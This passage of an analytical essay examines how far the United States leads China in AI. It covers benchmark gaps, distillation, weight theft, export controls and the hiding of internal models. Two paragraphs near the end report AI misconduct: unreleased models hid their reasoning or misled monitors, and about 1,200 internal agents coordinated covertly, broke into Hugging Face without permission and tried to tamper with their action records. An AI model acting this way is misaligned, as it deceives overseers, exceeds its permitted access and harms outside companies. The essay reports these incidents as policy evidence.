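Almost none of that difference came from mathematics, where both models scored between 96 and 100 per cent on all three tests. But on PortBench, a private test built by CAISI in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44. Tests on which both models score near 100 per cent cannot show which is better, so a developer who reports mostly such tests will appear to have caught up.

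CAISI is not neutral either, since part of its job is to help secure American leadership in AI. But it fixed its set of tests before it saw the results, and it found a smaller American lead over the next leading Chinese model, GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's overall ability level with that of an American model released six months earlier, and its hacking ability level with that of one released four months earlier. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of two Anthropic models, which were then three weeks and two months old.

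The UK's AI Security Institute got a similar result. It found recent open models four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (reported in Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). Those figures come from 70 narrow tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, which requires a model to chain many steps, GLM-5.2 got only as far as an American model nearly seven months older. Long tasks like this are closer to what a holder would need to turn a lead into power, so the gap of nearly seven months is probably more relevant.

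### Kimi K3

The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Axios covered it under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Kimi K3 had beaten the best American models in a public ranking for building the visible parts of websites.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the newsletter writer scaling01 (2026) estimated the gap between Chinese and US models in several ways. Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which gives more than half its weight to short coding problems and agent tasks, where a model works through a job with little supervision. It was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI later gave Kimi K3 a somewhat higher score than scaling01 had used, which puts the gap at the lower end of that range.

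Both figures are lags, which look backwards. scaling01 also forecast a catch-up time by extending the Chinese trend to the estimated score of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The trend reaches that score in March 2027, eleven months after the announcement. The forecast has a range of about nine to fourteen months and assumes that both the trend and the estimated score are right. The eleven-month estimate is still about twice the lag, as in Gan's example.

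*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found a clear gap in hacking ability between Kimi K3 and the best American models. In a simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In another test, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program in 41 attempts, while the best models did so in about 20.

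According to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), Kimi K3 also fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September in Artificial Analysis's ranking, after several American companies had released new models. A follower's gap can't narrow between its own releases, so it is smallest on the day a model comes out.

### Gaps in per cent

Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reported that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 per cent in March 2026, according to Stanford University's AI Index for 2026. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like the Elo ratings in chess.

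A percentage gap between such ratings means very little, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. The American model's rating was 1,503, so 2.7 per cent is about 40 points. If every rating were 1,000 points lower, voters would choose in exactly the same way, but the gap would be 8 per cent. A 40-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model about 56 times in 100. The gap had not been closing steadily either. According to Caixin Global, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was only 0.4 per cent behind in February 2025.

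The financial research firm Bloomberg Intelligence also gives the gap as a percentage. Its estimate fell from 9 per cent in May 2026 to 6 per cent in June, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, and to about 3 per cent by October, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state-owned China Daily. In the same China Daily article, Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, put the gap at two to three months. Seven weeks later, Ahmed (2026) gave a figure of up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* and pointed to export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

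These estimates from autumn 2026 conflict less directly than they seem to. A percentage gap on a set of tests shrinks as the leader nears full marks, even if the follower remains just as many months behind. Ahmed's figure is about how far Chinese models may fall behind. Zhang's two to three months is harder to reconcile with the government tests, in which no Chinese model's overall ability came that close to the frontier in 2026.

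### How soon rivals match the leader

For older models, the catch-up time can be measured. The table covers seven OpenAI models that set a new high on Epoch AI's index, and shows how many months passed before another developer, and then a Chinese developer, released a model that scored within a point of it or higher. The scores are those Epoch AI had published by September 2026 for models released up to mid-August.

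| OpenAI model | Released | First other developer to match it | Months | First Chinese developer to match it | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Anthropic | 11.6 | Alibaba | 14.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Anthropic | 2.3 | DeepSeek | 5.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | xAI | 2.8 | Moonshot AI | 6.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Google | 3.4 | Alibaba | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Anthropic | 1.8 | Moonshot AI | 7.1 |
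| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | Anthropic | 2.8 | none by mid-August | over 5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Anthropic | 1.5 | none by mid-August | over 3 |

No other model matched GPT-4 for almost a year. Since then, an American rival has matched each leading model in the table within three and a half months, while Chinese developers have taken five to eight months. These times are approximate, because a difference of one or two points in a model's score would change which model counts as the match. But the gap between the American and Chinese times is large and consistent, and the Chinese times show no sign of shrinking after 2024.

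These times also measure how long it takes to match a particular model, which the leader has usually improved on by then. OpenAI held the top score for most of the two years after September 2024. Google took it twice, for 16 days in spring 2025 and for 23 days that autumn, and Anthropic took it in June 2026 by less than a point, well within the margin of error.

In mid-August 2026 the American lead was the lead of two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, which were about five points, or four months, ahead of everyone else. Below them, the ranking mixed American and Chinese companies. Kimi K3 had 157.3 points, and Google's best-scoring model, from its line of smaller and cheaper models, had 157.1. Alibaba's best model was slightly ahead of xAI's and more than a point ahead of Meta's.

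The length of a window also depends on who those others are. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) writes that the American frontier is largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whereas dozens of Chinese companies build competitive models. Gul expects different Chinese companies to overtake in different abilities, as TikTok's owner ByteDance has become one of the leaders in AI video. In the table above, three different Chinese companies were each the first in China to match one of OpenAI's models, so a leader could not protect its lead by outrunning or disabling just one of them.

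### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from the public because of its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access only to selected organisations, which were to use the model to secure their own software. According to scaling01, Anthropic employees had been able to use a version since 24 February. CAISI tested the model, so the US government also had some access.

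CAISI's comparison of rival models included ExploitBench and CTF-Archive. In ExploitBench, a model receives a version of the software that runs web code in Chrome, along with the patch for a known flaw in it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. CTF-Archive is a set of 285 hacking puzzles. CAISI turned off the outer layer of safeguards on the American models so that refusals would not hide what they could do.

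| Test | Mythos Preview (announced 7 April) | GPT-5.5 (23 April) | Claude Opus 4.8 (28 May) | GLM-5.2 (16 June) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 57% | 41% | 38% | 21% |
| CTF-Archive | 66% | 71% | 48% | 39% |
| PortBench (software) | 80% | 78% | 61% | 42% |

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and CAISI found the two models equally good at hacking puzzles and at rewriting software. They were also level in general ability. From Anthropic's own figures, scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview would score about 161 on Epoch AI's index, with a range of 158 to 166. The strongest version of GPT-5.5 scored 161.7.

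Mythos Preview stayed well ahead in building attacks. Kimi K3 scored only 32 per cent on ExploitBench in the UK AISI and CAISI assessment in July, more than three months after Anthropic's announcement. By then, however, the ability to complete the simulated network attack was no longer limited to a few models. Four publicly released closed models had done it, and Kimi K3 succeeded in one attempt out of ten.

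Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published in June 2026, judged the jump in exploiting flaws to be real and estimated that it came about seven months earlier than past progress would have predicted. Rivals may also have beaten the trend, so this figure does not measure Anthropic's lead over them. On two of the three tests above, Anthropic had just over two weeks from the announcement, or two months from the first internal use, before anyone could match it.

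Epoch AI found the practical gain in discovering flaws less clear. In ExploitBench, the model is given a flaw that someone else has already found, and the simulated network has no defenders. A real attacker would have to find an unknown flaw, avoid detection and act before the owner repaired the software. Anthropic was far from a decisive advantage even in the field where its lead was largest, and it used that lead to help others remove the flaws an attacker would need.

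### The difference in compute

The gap between the United States and China is much wider in hardware than in test scores. The United States has 5,427 AI data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Caixin Global's summary of the Stanford index. The number of data centres is a poor measure of computing power because sites vary greatly in size, but estimates of the compute used for individual models also suggest that the United States is ahead.

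Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot AI used about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train its best model of 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch's estimates for GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 are about 16 and 120 times as high, though it labels both speculative. Yet Grok 4 and Kimi K2 Thinking, released four months apart, scored within a point of each other.

Davidson and Houlden estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year. At that rate, a sixteenfold difference in hardware alone would be worth more than a year of progress. Chinese developers were usually only five to eight months behind, so either they made up some of the difference by other means or the compute estimates are too high.

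Hardware also determines how much work a finished model can do. If two countries had equally good models of the same size, the one with ten times the compute could run roughly ten times as many copies as automated researchers or hackers, or run them faster. Benchmarks don't measure this advantage because they compare one copy of a model with another. scaling01 points out that it would matter in an open race or a war, and thinks the usual figures therefore understate the American lead.

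## How rivals catch up and what slows them

Chinese developers may have stayed close to the frontier partly by learning from the companies ahead of them. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish between what China gets from its own talent, data and chips and what it gets from the United States. The second category includes smuggled chips, espionage, returning researchers, purchased training material, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

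A leader can cut off only what rivals get from it. If it stopped selling and publishing, a rival that relied mainly on borrowed progress would slow down, but one with its own ideas and chips would carry on. Nobody has measured how much of China's progress is borrowed, and the evidence is much better for some channels of borrowing than for others.

### Independent discovery

No security measure can stop a rival from rediscovering what the leader knows. Rediscovery is most likely when many competent teams start from the same public research and work on the same problems. Some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, while others might remain valuable for years, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The study does not estimate a typical duration.

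The follower's search may also be easier than the leader's was. *Against racing to AGI* cites the argument that extra compute and data bring diminishing returns, so pushing the frontier forward takes more resources than reaching it. The follower also knows the goal is achievable, which saves it from some dead ends.

### Announcements and published methods

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It kept the training method secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons. But it published graphs showing that o1's score on a mathematics competition rose steadily with more training and more time to think. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that even this disclosure made similar systems much easier to reproduce, because rivals now knew that the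 approach worked and that more compute would improve the results.

DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks after OpenAI previewed o1. In January 2025 it released the finished model, R1, along with its weights and a paper explaining the training. Davidson describes R1 as a copy of American training techniques, with improvements. However, DeepSeek had published the learning algorithm behind R1 in February 2024, seven months before o1's preview. DeepSeek was already close, and the preview might have been much less useful to a rival that was further behind.

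Ideas like these can make up for a shortage of hardware. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, efficiency roughly triples each year, so copying a year's worth of the leader's ideas would help a rival about as much as tripling its hardware. The rival would still need chips, data and engineers. DeepSeek's widely quoted $5.6 million training cost covered only the final run for its V3 model, and analysts estimate that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

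### Staff who change employer

Researchers can take a method to a competitor without copying any files. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Anthropic was later the first company to match GPT-4. They had left OpenAI about three years before that match, so they probably brought skill and judgement more than current secrets. California, where most of the leading American AI companies are based, does not enforce non-compete clauses, so employers there cannot stop a researcher from joining a rival, though they can sue over stolen secrets.

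RAND's evidence on leaks through people is the judgement of 20 experts, who considered such leaks highly feasible for every class of attacker, including the weakest. People can leak ideas without meaning any harm, in a conference talk or a casual conversation. The experts thought that even an idea as valuable as the attention mechanism, which underlies modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

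### Distillation

To distil a competitor's model, a company sends that model many tasks, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The company's model learns from worked solutions that it would otherwise have to find by trial and error. The technique is standard, and leading developers use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about companies that use it on a competitor's model in breach of the terms of use.

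Anthropic made three sets of accusations in 2026, starting with *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. The table shows the number of exchanges with its model Claude that Anthropic attributed to the companies it accused.

| Date of accusation | Companies accused | Exchanges alleged |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax | over 16 million |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | over 28.8 million |
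| September 2026 | Alibaba (151 million), Moonshot AI and others | nearly 200 million |

The June figure comes from *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October 2026 by the American think tank SCSP. The September figures come from Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026). The periods may overlap, so adding the totals could double-count. SCSP stresses that the counts it reports are the provider's own allegations and have not been independently verified.

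The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a company gained. Anthropic attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek and 13 million to MiniMax, yet in April the US government's testers described a DeepSeek model as the most capable Chinese model they had examined.

The NSA, CISA and FBI made broader accusations against six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), calling distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development. The agencies inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which do not show how much distillation contributed to the resulting models. Their timeline is also confusing. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, but the agencies list them among the models that DeepSeek used for R1 and V3 between late 2024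 and mid-2025. If DeepSeek used them, it must have been for later versions.

The agencies also allege that Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, so if the allegation is true, a rival took just over five weeks to train on data from the leader's new model and announce the result. OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on 30 September, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

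DeepSeek has denied training R1 on reasoning examples copied from OpenAI, though it said the web pages in its training data might contain text written by OpenAI's models. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article for China's state-run Global Times, a former research director at the Chinese AI company SenseTime calls the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Prominent US developers also now build products on Chinese open models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026), but the Chinese companies chose to publish those models' weights.

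It is hard to tell how much distillation has narrowed the gap because, as SCSP points out, benchmark scores do not separate its effects from those of Chinese developers' own engineering. By SCSP's approximate reading of Epoch AI's index, the American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The alleged distillation campaigns became much larger in 2026, but Chinese developers did not catch up.

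This would make sense if distillation mainly keeps a follower close behind. A follower cannot distill a model that the leader keeps to itself, and a follower that depends on distillation has to wait for each new release.

### Stolen weights

A rival that steals a model's weights can skip the research, the data collection and the training run. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) compares reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra with the cost of running such a model, which was less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief would also need to know the model's design, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

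For the study, Sella Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They identified 38 methods that could contribute to a theft, from ordinary hacking to bribery and armed break-ins, and found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them against real targets. The experts agreed that insiders were a serious risk, but were more divided about what the most capable states could do. Nevo and colleagues think the public record understates the threat from states, because most successful state operations stay secret.

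A model can leak without a foreign intelligence service stealing it. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked. In 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online after Meta had shared them with researchers. The second case was in 2024, when a customer's employee leaked a model from the French company Mistral.

RAND also defined five security levels, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the one before. Level 5 is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. According to *Against racing to AGI*, the general belief in 2025 was that AI companies had reached levels 2 to 3, could not prevent theft by a state, and were very unlikely to reach level 4 or 5 within a few months. The first version of a detailed standard for level 5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in 2026.

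A rival that steals a model gets only the current version, and falls behind again unless it can improve that model or steal the next one. During an intelligence explosion, stolen weights could give the rival its own automated researchers, but a copy only a month old might already be a generation out of date. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that a stolen research idea can be worth more than any single model, because the thief can use it in every later model.

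### Chips and export controls

A rival with enough money can buy the same hardware as the leader if governments allow the sale. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Nvidia responded by making a version of its best chip with slower connections between chips, which complied with the rules. The US government banned exports of that version to China too in October 2023, but DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about two thousand of them. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

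Such controls are expensive for the seller. In May 2025 Nvidia told investors that new restrictions on the H20, another chip it had designed for China, had led to a $4.5 billion charge, mainly for excess stock, and would cost it about $8 billion in sales in the following quarter. The controls also give the excluded country a reason to make its own chips. In June 2026 the Chinese food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0, which Gul says it trained without Nvidia hardware. The model shows that a ban need not stop a rival from training competitive models, though one model does not show that Chinese chips are as good or as plentiful as American ones.

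Controls also take time to work, because chips sold before a ban can keep running for years. Controls could help a country preserve a hardware advantage built up over a decade, but a leader that expected its advantage to last six months would gain little from a ban that started on the first day of its lead.

A company can also try to buy up chips before its rivals do. In October 2025 OpenAI signed preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK Hynix for up to 900,000 wafers of memory chips a month, about 40 per cent of world output according to press reports. OpenAI said it needed the memory for its own data centres, and there is no evidence that it meant to deprive its competitors, but an order of that size could leave less for them. Buying on this scale requires a huge financial commitment, and if it raises prices, manufacturers have more reason to expand. It would also do little against a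 state that has its own chip industry and can reserve the output for its own developers.

### The cost of withholding, security and lobbying

A developer can fully prevent distillation only by not selling access to its model, which means giving up the revenue. Refusing only some customers loses less revenue but is less effective. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that this would cost the company the low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. The distillation campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba in June began seven months after this restriction and used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts.

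Direct distillation attacks may be fairly easy to stop, but rivals can also buy conversations that other people have had with a model (Martindale 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). The US agencies advise companies to look for suspicious use, share what they find and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Altered answers would also harm legitimate customers suspected by mistake.

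Davidson points out that a single company has little reason to refuse a sale if a competitor will make it instead. He expects that preventing diffusion would take a large, coordinated government effort to block many sales that would have made the country richer. A company that keeps its research results secret loses fewer sales, but it also loses outside criticism and may struggle to recruit scientists who want to publish.

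Strict security also slows research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five levels of security for ideas, like those for weights. The first two are mostly good practice that many companies may already follow, and the team thinks an ordinary company could probably reach the third. The top two require isolated facilities, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication, and companies might need government help to reach them. Researchers would know only the parts of the work they needed, but research often advances when people combine ideas from different parts of a project.

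A leader that locked down its research would make theft harder but might also slow itself down. If secrecy reduced its pace by 10 per cent, for example, the leader would lose about five weeks of its lead each year. Secrecy would be worthwhile only if it delayed rivals by more than that.

The last option is to lobby for rules that make it harder to compete. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to the US Senate that the most capable models should require a government licence. Critics said this would protect companies that already had such models. A licence could both make AI safer and keep out newcomers, so we can't tell from its effect on competition why a company supports it. Such rules also bind the leader, take a long time to pass and do not apply to foreign rivals in their own countries. They may also provoke retaliation. According to Martindale, China threatened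 "countermeasures" in September 2026 if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

### How long secret methods have stayed secret

Britain tried for more than a century to keep its industrial methods at home. In 1719 Parliament outlawed recruiting skilled workers for jobs abroad, and in 1774 it banned exports of some textile machinery. It repealed the restrictions on workers in 1824 and the last ban on exporting machinery in 1843.

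Richard Arkwright patented his water-powered spinning machine in 1769. Twenty years later, the Rhode Island merchant Moses Brown owned imitations of British spinning machines but could not get them to work properly. Samuel Slater, who had served an apprenticeship with one of Arkwright's partners, emigrated in 1789 with the designs in his memory. By the end of 1790, Brown's mill was spinning cotton on machines Slater had built. The technology took 21 years to reach America in working order, but only about a year once someone who understood it had arrived. Britain's cotton industry nevertheless stayed ahead for decades, partly because it kept improving its machines.

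Rivals can also discover a method independently, without any leak. Public-key cryptography allows two people to communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. James Ellis of the British intelligence agency GCHQ showed in 1970 that it was possible, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea independently in 1976, and three researchers at MIT announced the equivalent of Cocks's method in 1977.

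GCHQ kept its discovery of public-key cryptography secret until 1997, but it was alone in knowing the idea for only about six years and the method for about four. It made little use of either before others discovered them, partly because the computers of the day were too slow.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examined about 200 software flaws that a private group had found and learned to exploit. On average, a flaw stayed out of public knowledge for 6.9 years after its discovery. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders would find about 5.7 per cent of a given stock of flaws within a year. In another 2017 study, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used different data and put the rate at 15 to 20 per cent. At a constant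 5.7 per cent a year, outsiders would take about 12 years to find half the stock, while at the higher rates they would take only three or four.

Both studies predate AI systems that are good at finding flaws. A flaw can also stay hidden because software contains so many others and few people are looking for that particular one. Every leading laboratory is looking for better ways to train AI models, so a better training method is more like Cocks's method than like a software flaw, except that far more people are searching for it. If everyone's research sped up tenfold, a secret that would have lasted four years might last about five months.

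### Whether copying would speed up too

Kokotajlo argued in a debate with Davidson that automated research would make leaks much rarer because, as Bostrom also reasoned, a rival would have no human researchers to hire or bribe. He thinks a leader could stop its AI systems from leaking far more easily than it could silence a whole industry of people. He also expects a leader further into an intelligence explosion to be much harder to hack. This assumes that the leader controls its AI systems well enough to rely on them to keep its secrets.

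He also argued that the remaining forms of copying would be too slow. Human engineers need months or years to buy a new product, take it apart and learn to make it. If the leader is progressing a hundred times as fast as before, the product will be obsolete before the copy is ready.

Davidson agrees that spying and hacking would decline but thinks they account for only a small part of diffusion. Selling products and announcing results matter more, and he expects companies to keep selling. In his view, AI will make mental work abundant, and this work will be worth most when combined with manual labour, machines and raw materials. No single country, including the United States, has most of these. American AI companies would therefore compete to have their systems direct workers in, say, German factories. The new machines would be in Germany, where it would be very hard to stop others from copying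 them. The US government could forbid this business, but the companies would then lose a great deal of revenue and might also lose their customers to Chinese competitors.

Davidson also asked why AI would speed up invention more than copying, since a copier starts with more clues. It turned out that Davidson was thinking of a follower with AI about as good as the leader's, while Kokotajlo was thinking of one with much worse AI or none. Kokotajlo conceded that if countries such as Germany and France had their own equally capable AI workforces, diffusion might speed up almost as much as research. Davidson accepted that in a very fast intelligence explosion, a six-month lead might mean a millionfold difference in effective compute. Germany, he thought, might well be unable to catch up then, even using Chinese AI.

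They still disagreed about how easily a follower could buy what it needed. Davidson argued that if two American projects were level, or if many companies resold one project's AI, German companies could probably rent AI good enough to help them copy American products. A single company that owned both the AI and the products would have a strong reason to refuse to rent it out. It might also train its AI to recognise attempts at copying and refuse to help, which would be a stronger barrier than today's terms of use. Those terms forbid customers to train competing models on a model's outputs, but if Anthropic's accusations are true, they have not stopped large-scale distillation.

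The leader may also depend on companies that can work with its rivals instead. Davidson's example is ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. If the leader offered poor terms, ASML could wait six months and deal with the runner-up. Kokotajlo replied that the leader could buy from ASML's suppliers, hire its staff or try to take it over. Davidson thought working around ASML would still take many months, which could use up most of a short lead.

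They also differed on what would happen once AI progress slowed. Davidson thought followers would then get AI about as good as the leader's, and could use it to catch up if new factories and robots took many years to spread. Kokotajlo expected the leader to start building those factories and robots before the intelligence explosion ended, and to keep its best AI and machines for itself while selling weaker versions. The leader could protect its secrets this way only if the weaker versions earned enough to pay for the expansion and were not good enough to help rivals copy the rest.

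## Concealing the lead, and how rivals might respond to it

A leader that sold weaker AI and kept the best for itself would delay the copying of its methods, and it might also hide how far ahead it was. Hiding the lead would delay opposition from governments, staff and voters as well as rivals, because a government cannot regulate or take over a system it does not know about, and staff and voters cannot object to one.

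A developer can hide how it built a model without hiding what the model can do, and vice versa. Anthropic did not reveal how it had trained Claude Mythos Preview, but it disclosed how well the model could hack. Another company could use well-known methods and hide only how capable the resulting model is.

A project may also hide its lead from some people and not others. The Manhattan Project hid its work from Americans better than from the Soviet Union, whose spies reported on it long before there was a bomb. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, asked about a huge plant in Washington State, which was meant to make plutonium. The Secretary of War told him the work was secret, and Truman dropped the matter. He learned the details only in April 1945, after he had become president.

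### Models that stay inside the company

Developers test their newest models and use them for research before customers get access. Anthropic employees had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. A six-week delay hides little progress at today's pace. If AI progress were ten times as fast, the same delay would hide more than a year's worth of progress at today's pace, even if the company were no more secretive.

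By late 2026 the gap between internal and public models seems to have been large. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. The models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some had hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them.

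This gap is hard to quantify. The best public evidence comes from mathematics, where an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs. These results clearly show that the internal models are strong, but they are weaker evidence of how well the models do work that a computer cannot check, such as running a company or planning a war.

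Unreleased models also make the measured gaps between developers less reliable. The leader's true lead is the gap between released models, plus the time the leader holds its models back, minus the time the follower holds back its own. If the public gap is four months and the leader waits six months to release while the follower waits one, the true lead is nine months. If the follower waits longer than the leader, the public gap overstates the lead.

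According to Mills, people inside and outside OpenAI and Anthropic are debating whether the companies should stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. Outsiders might still get some access through products for business, science and mathematics. Others question whether the companies should train new models at all. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

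The employees are concerned about safety, but a company that wanted a secret advantage would adopt the same policy. Outsiders cannot distil or test a model they cannot use. The model can still do the company's research, so the lead might grow while the public evidence of it shrank. The main pressure against secrecy is financial, because the company loses sales and still has to show investors some sign of progress. This may be one reason both companies publicised their mathematical results.

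### What could give a lead away

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state project to build superintelligence would be very unlikely to stay secret. A rival could watch its energy use, building sites, supply chains and the movements of its researchers. Large data centres are visible from space, and only a few companies make the chips they use.

These signs show how much hardware a project has, but not how the project uses it. A company that moved half its chips from serving customers to automated research would look much the same in a satellite image. A superintelligence project would probably not be as easy to tell apart from civilian AI as Katzke and Futerman expected if it were run by a company that already sells AI to the public and can do both kinds of work on the same chips. They accept that monitoring would become harder if developers could spread a training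 run over many sites or needed much less compute.

Sudden silence can also reveal secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that the research had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme. The leading AI companies already publish little about their best methods, so further silence from them would be a weaker clue.

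Staff are probably a better source. The people who spoke to Axios revealed a large internal lead but, as far as anyone can tell, didn't give away how to reproduce it. A company could limit such leaks by telling fewer people, and automation would make this easier because fewer people would need to know.

A model's actions can also expose it. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 internal AI agents a set of hacking tests that each was supposed to complete alone. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. When OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the incident in July 2026, outsiders learned about the abilities of a system they could not use.

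Using a lead leaves traces too. Factories, weapons and unusual profits are harder to hide than a model, so a holder may be able to conceal its lead only until it starts turning that lead into other kinds of power. Hacking is a partial exception, because a successful intruder can go unnoticed for months.

### What companies have to report

The law does little to reveal an internal lead. Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, warn that a company could automate much of its AI research without outsiders knowing. They cite rules from California, New York and the European Union, which either do not adequately cover the internal use of AI for research or do not specify what a company must measure.

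California's SB 53 goes further than most laws. It requires the largest developers to send the state government summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, and it protects some whistleblowers. But a company can comply without disclosing how far its best internal model is ahead of its public one. Some companies voluntarily publish figures, such as Anthropic's estimate of the share of its research that AI does, but the coverage is patchy and each company chooses its own measures.

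Chan and colleagues propose that companies give governments and independent auditors standard reports on the share of research contributions that come from AI, how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, and incidents involving internal models. The reports would also show how companies divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. Current estimates of whether automated research would accelerate are poor, and this data would improve them. Governments could also require outside tests before a company uses a new model internally, or station auditors inside the company, as American regulators do at nuclear power plants. The strictest rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

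Such reports would make it much harder for a company to hide a lead from its own government, but foreign governments might not see them. The reports would also give the government new power over the companies. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system for constraining AI research could let a government slow every company except a favoured one. If the government ran the leading project, the reports would need to go to a body independent of it, such as a legislature or a court.

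### The threat to sabotage a bid for dominance

A rival that discovers the lead can try to catch up, negotiate or attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect powerful states to threaten sabotage against any AI project that might let a rival dominate them. They want to turn this threat into a stable system of deterrence, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

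The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but whereas a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, a state practising MAIM would disrupt a project before it could succeed. It would start with covert sabotage and, if that failed, move on to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or power stations, and finally wider hostilities. Starting small gives the other side a chance to back down. The clearest trigger would be what Hendrycks calls an intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AI systems do AI research with no people involved.

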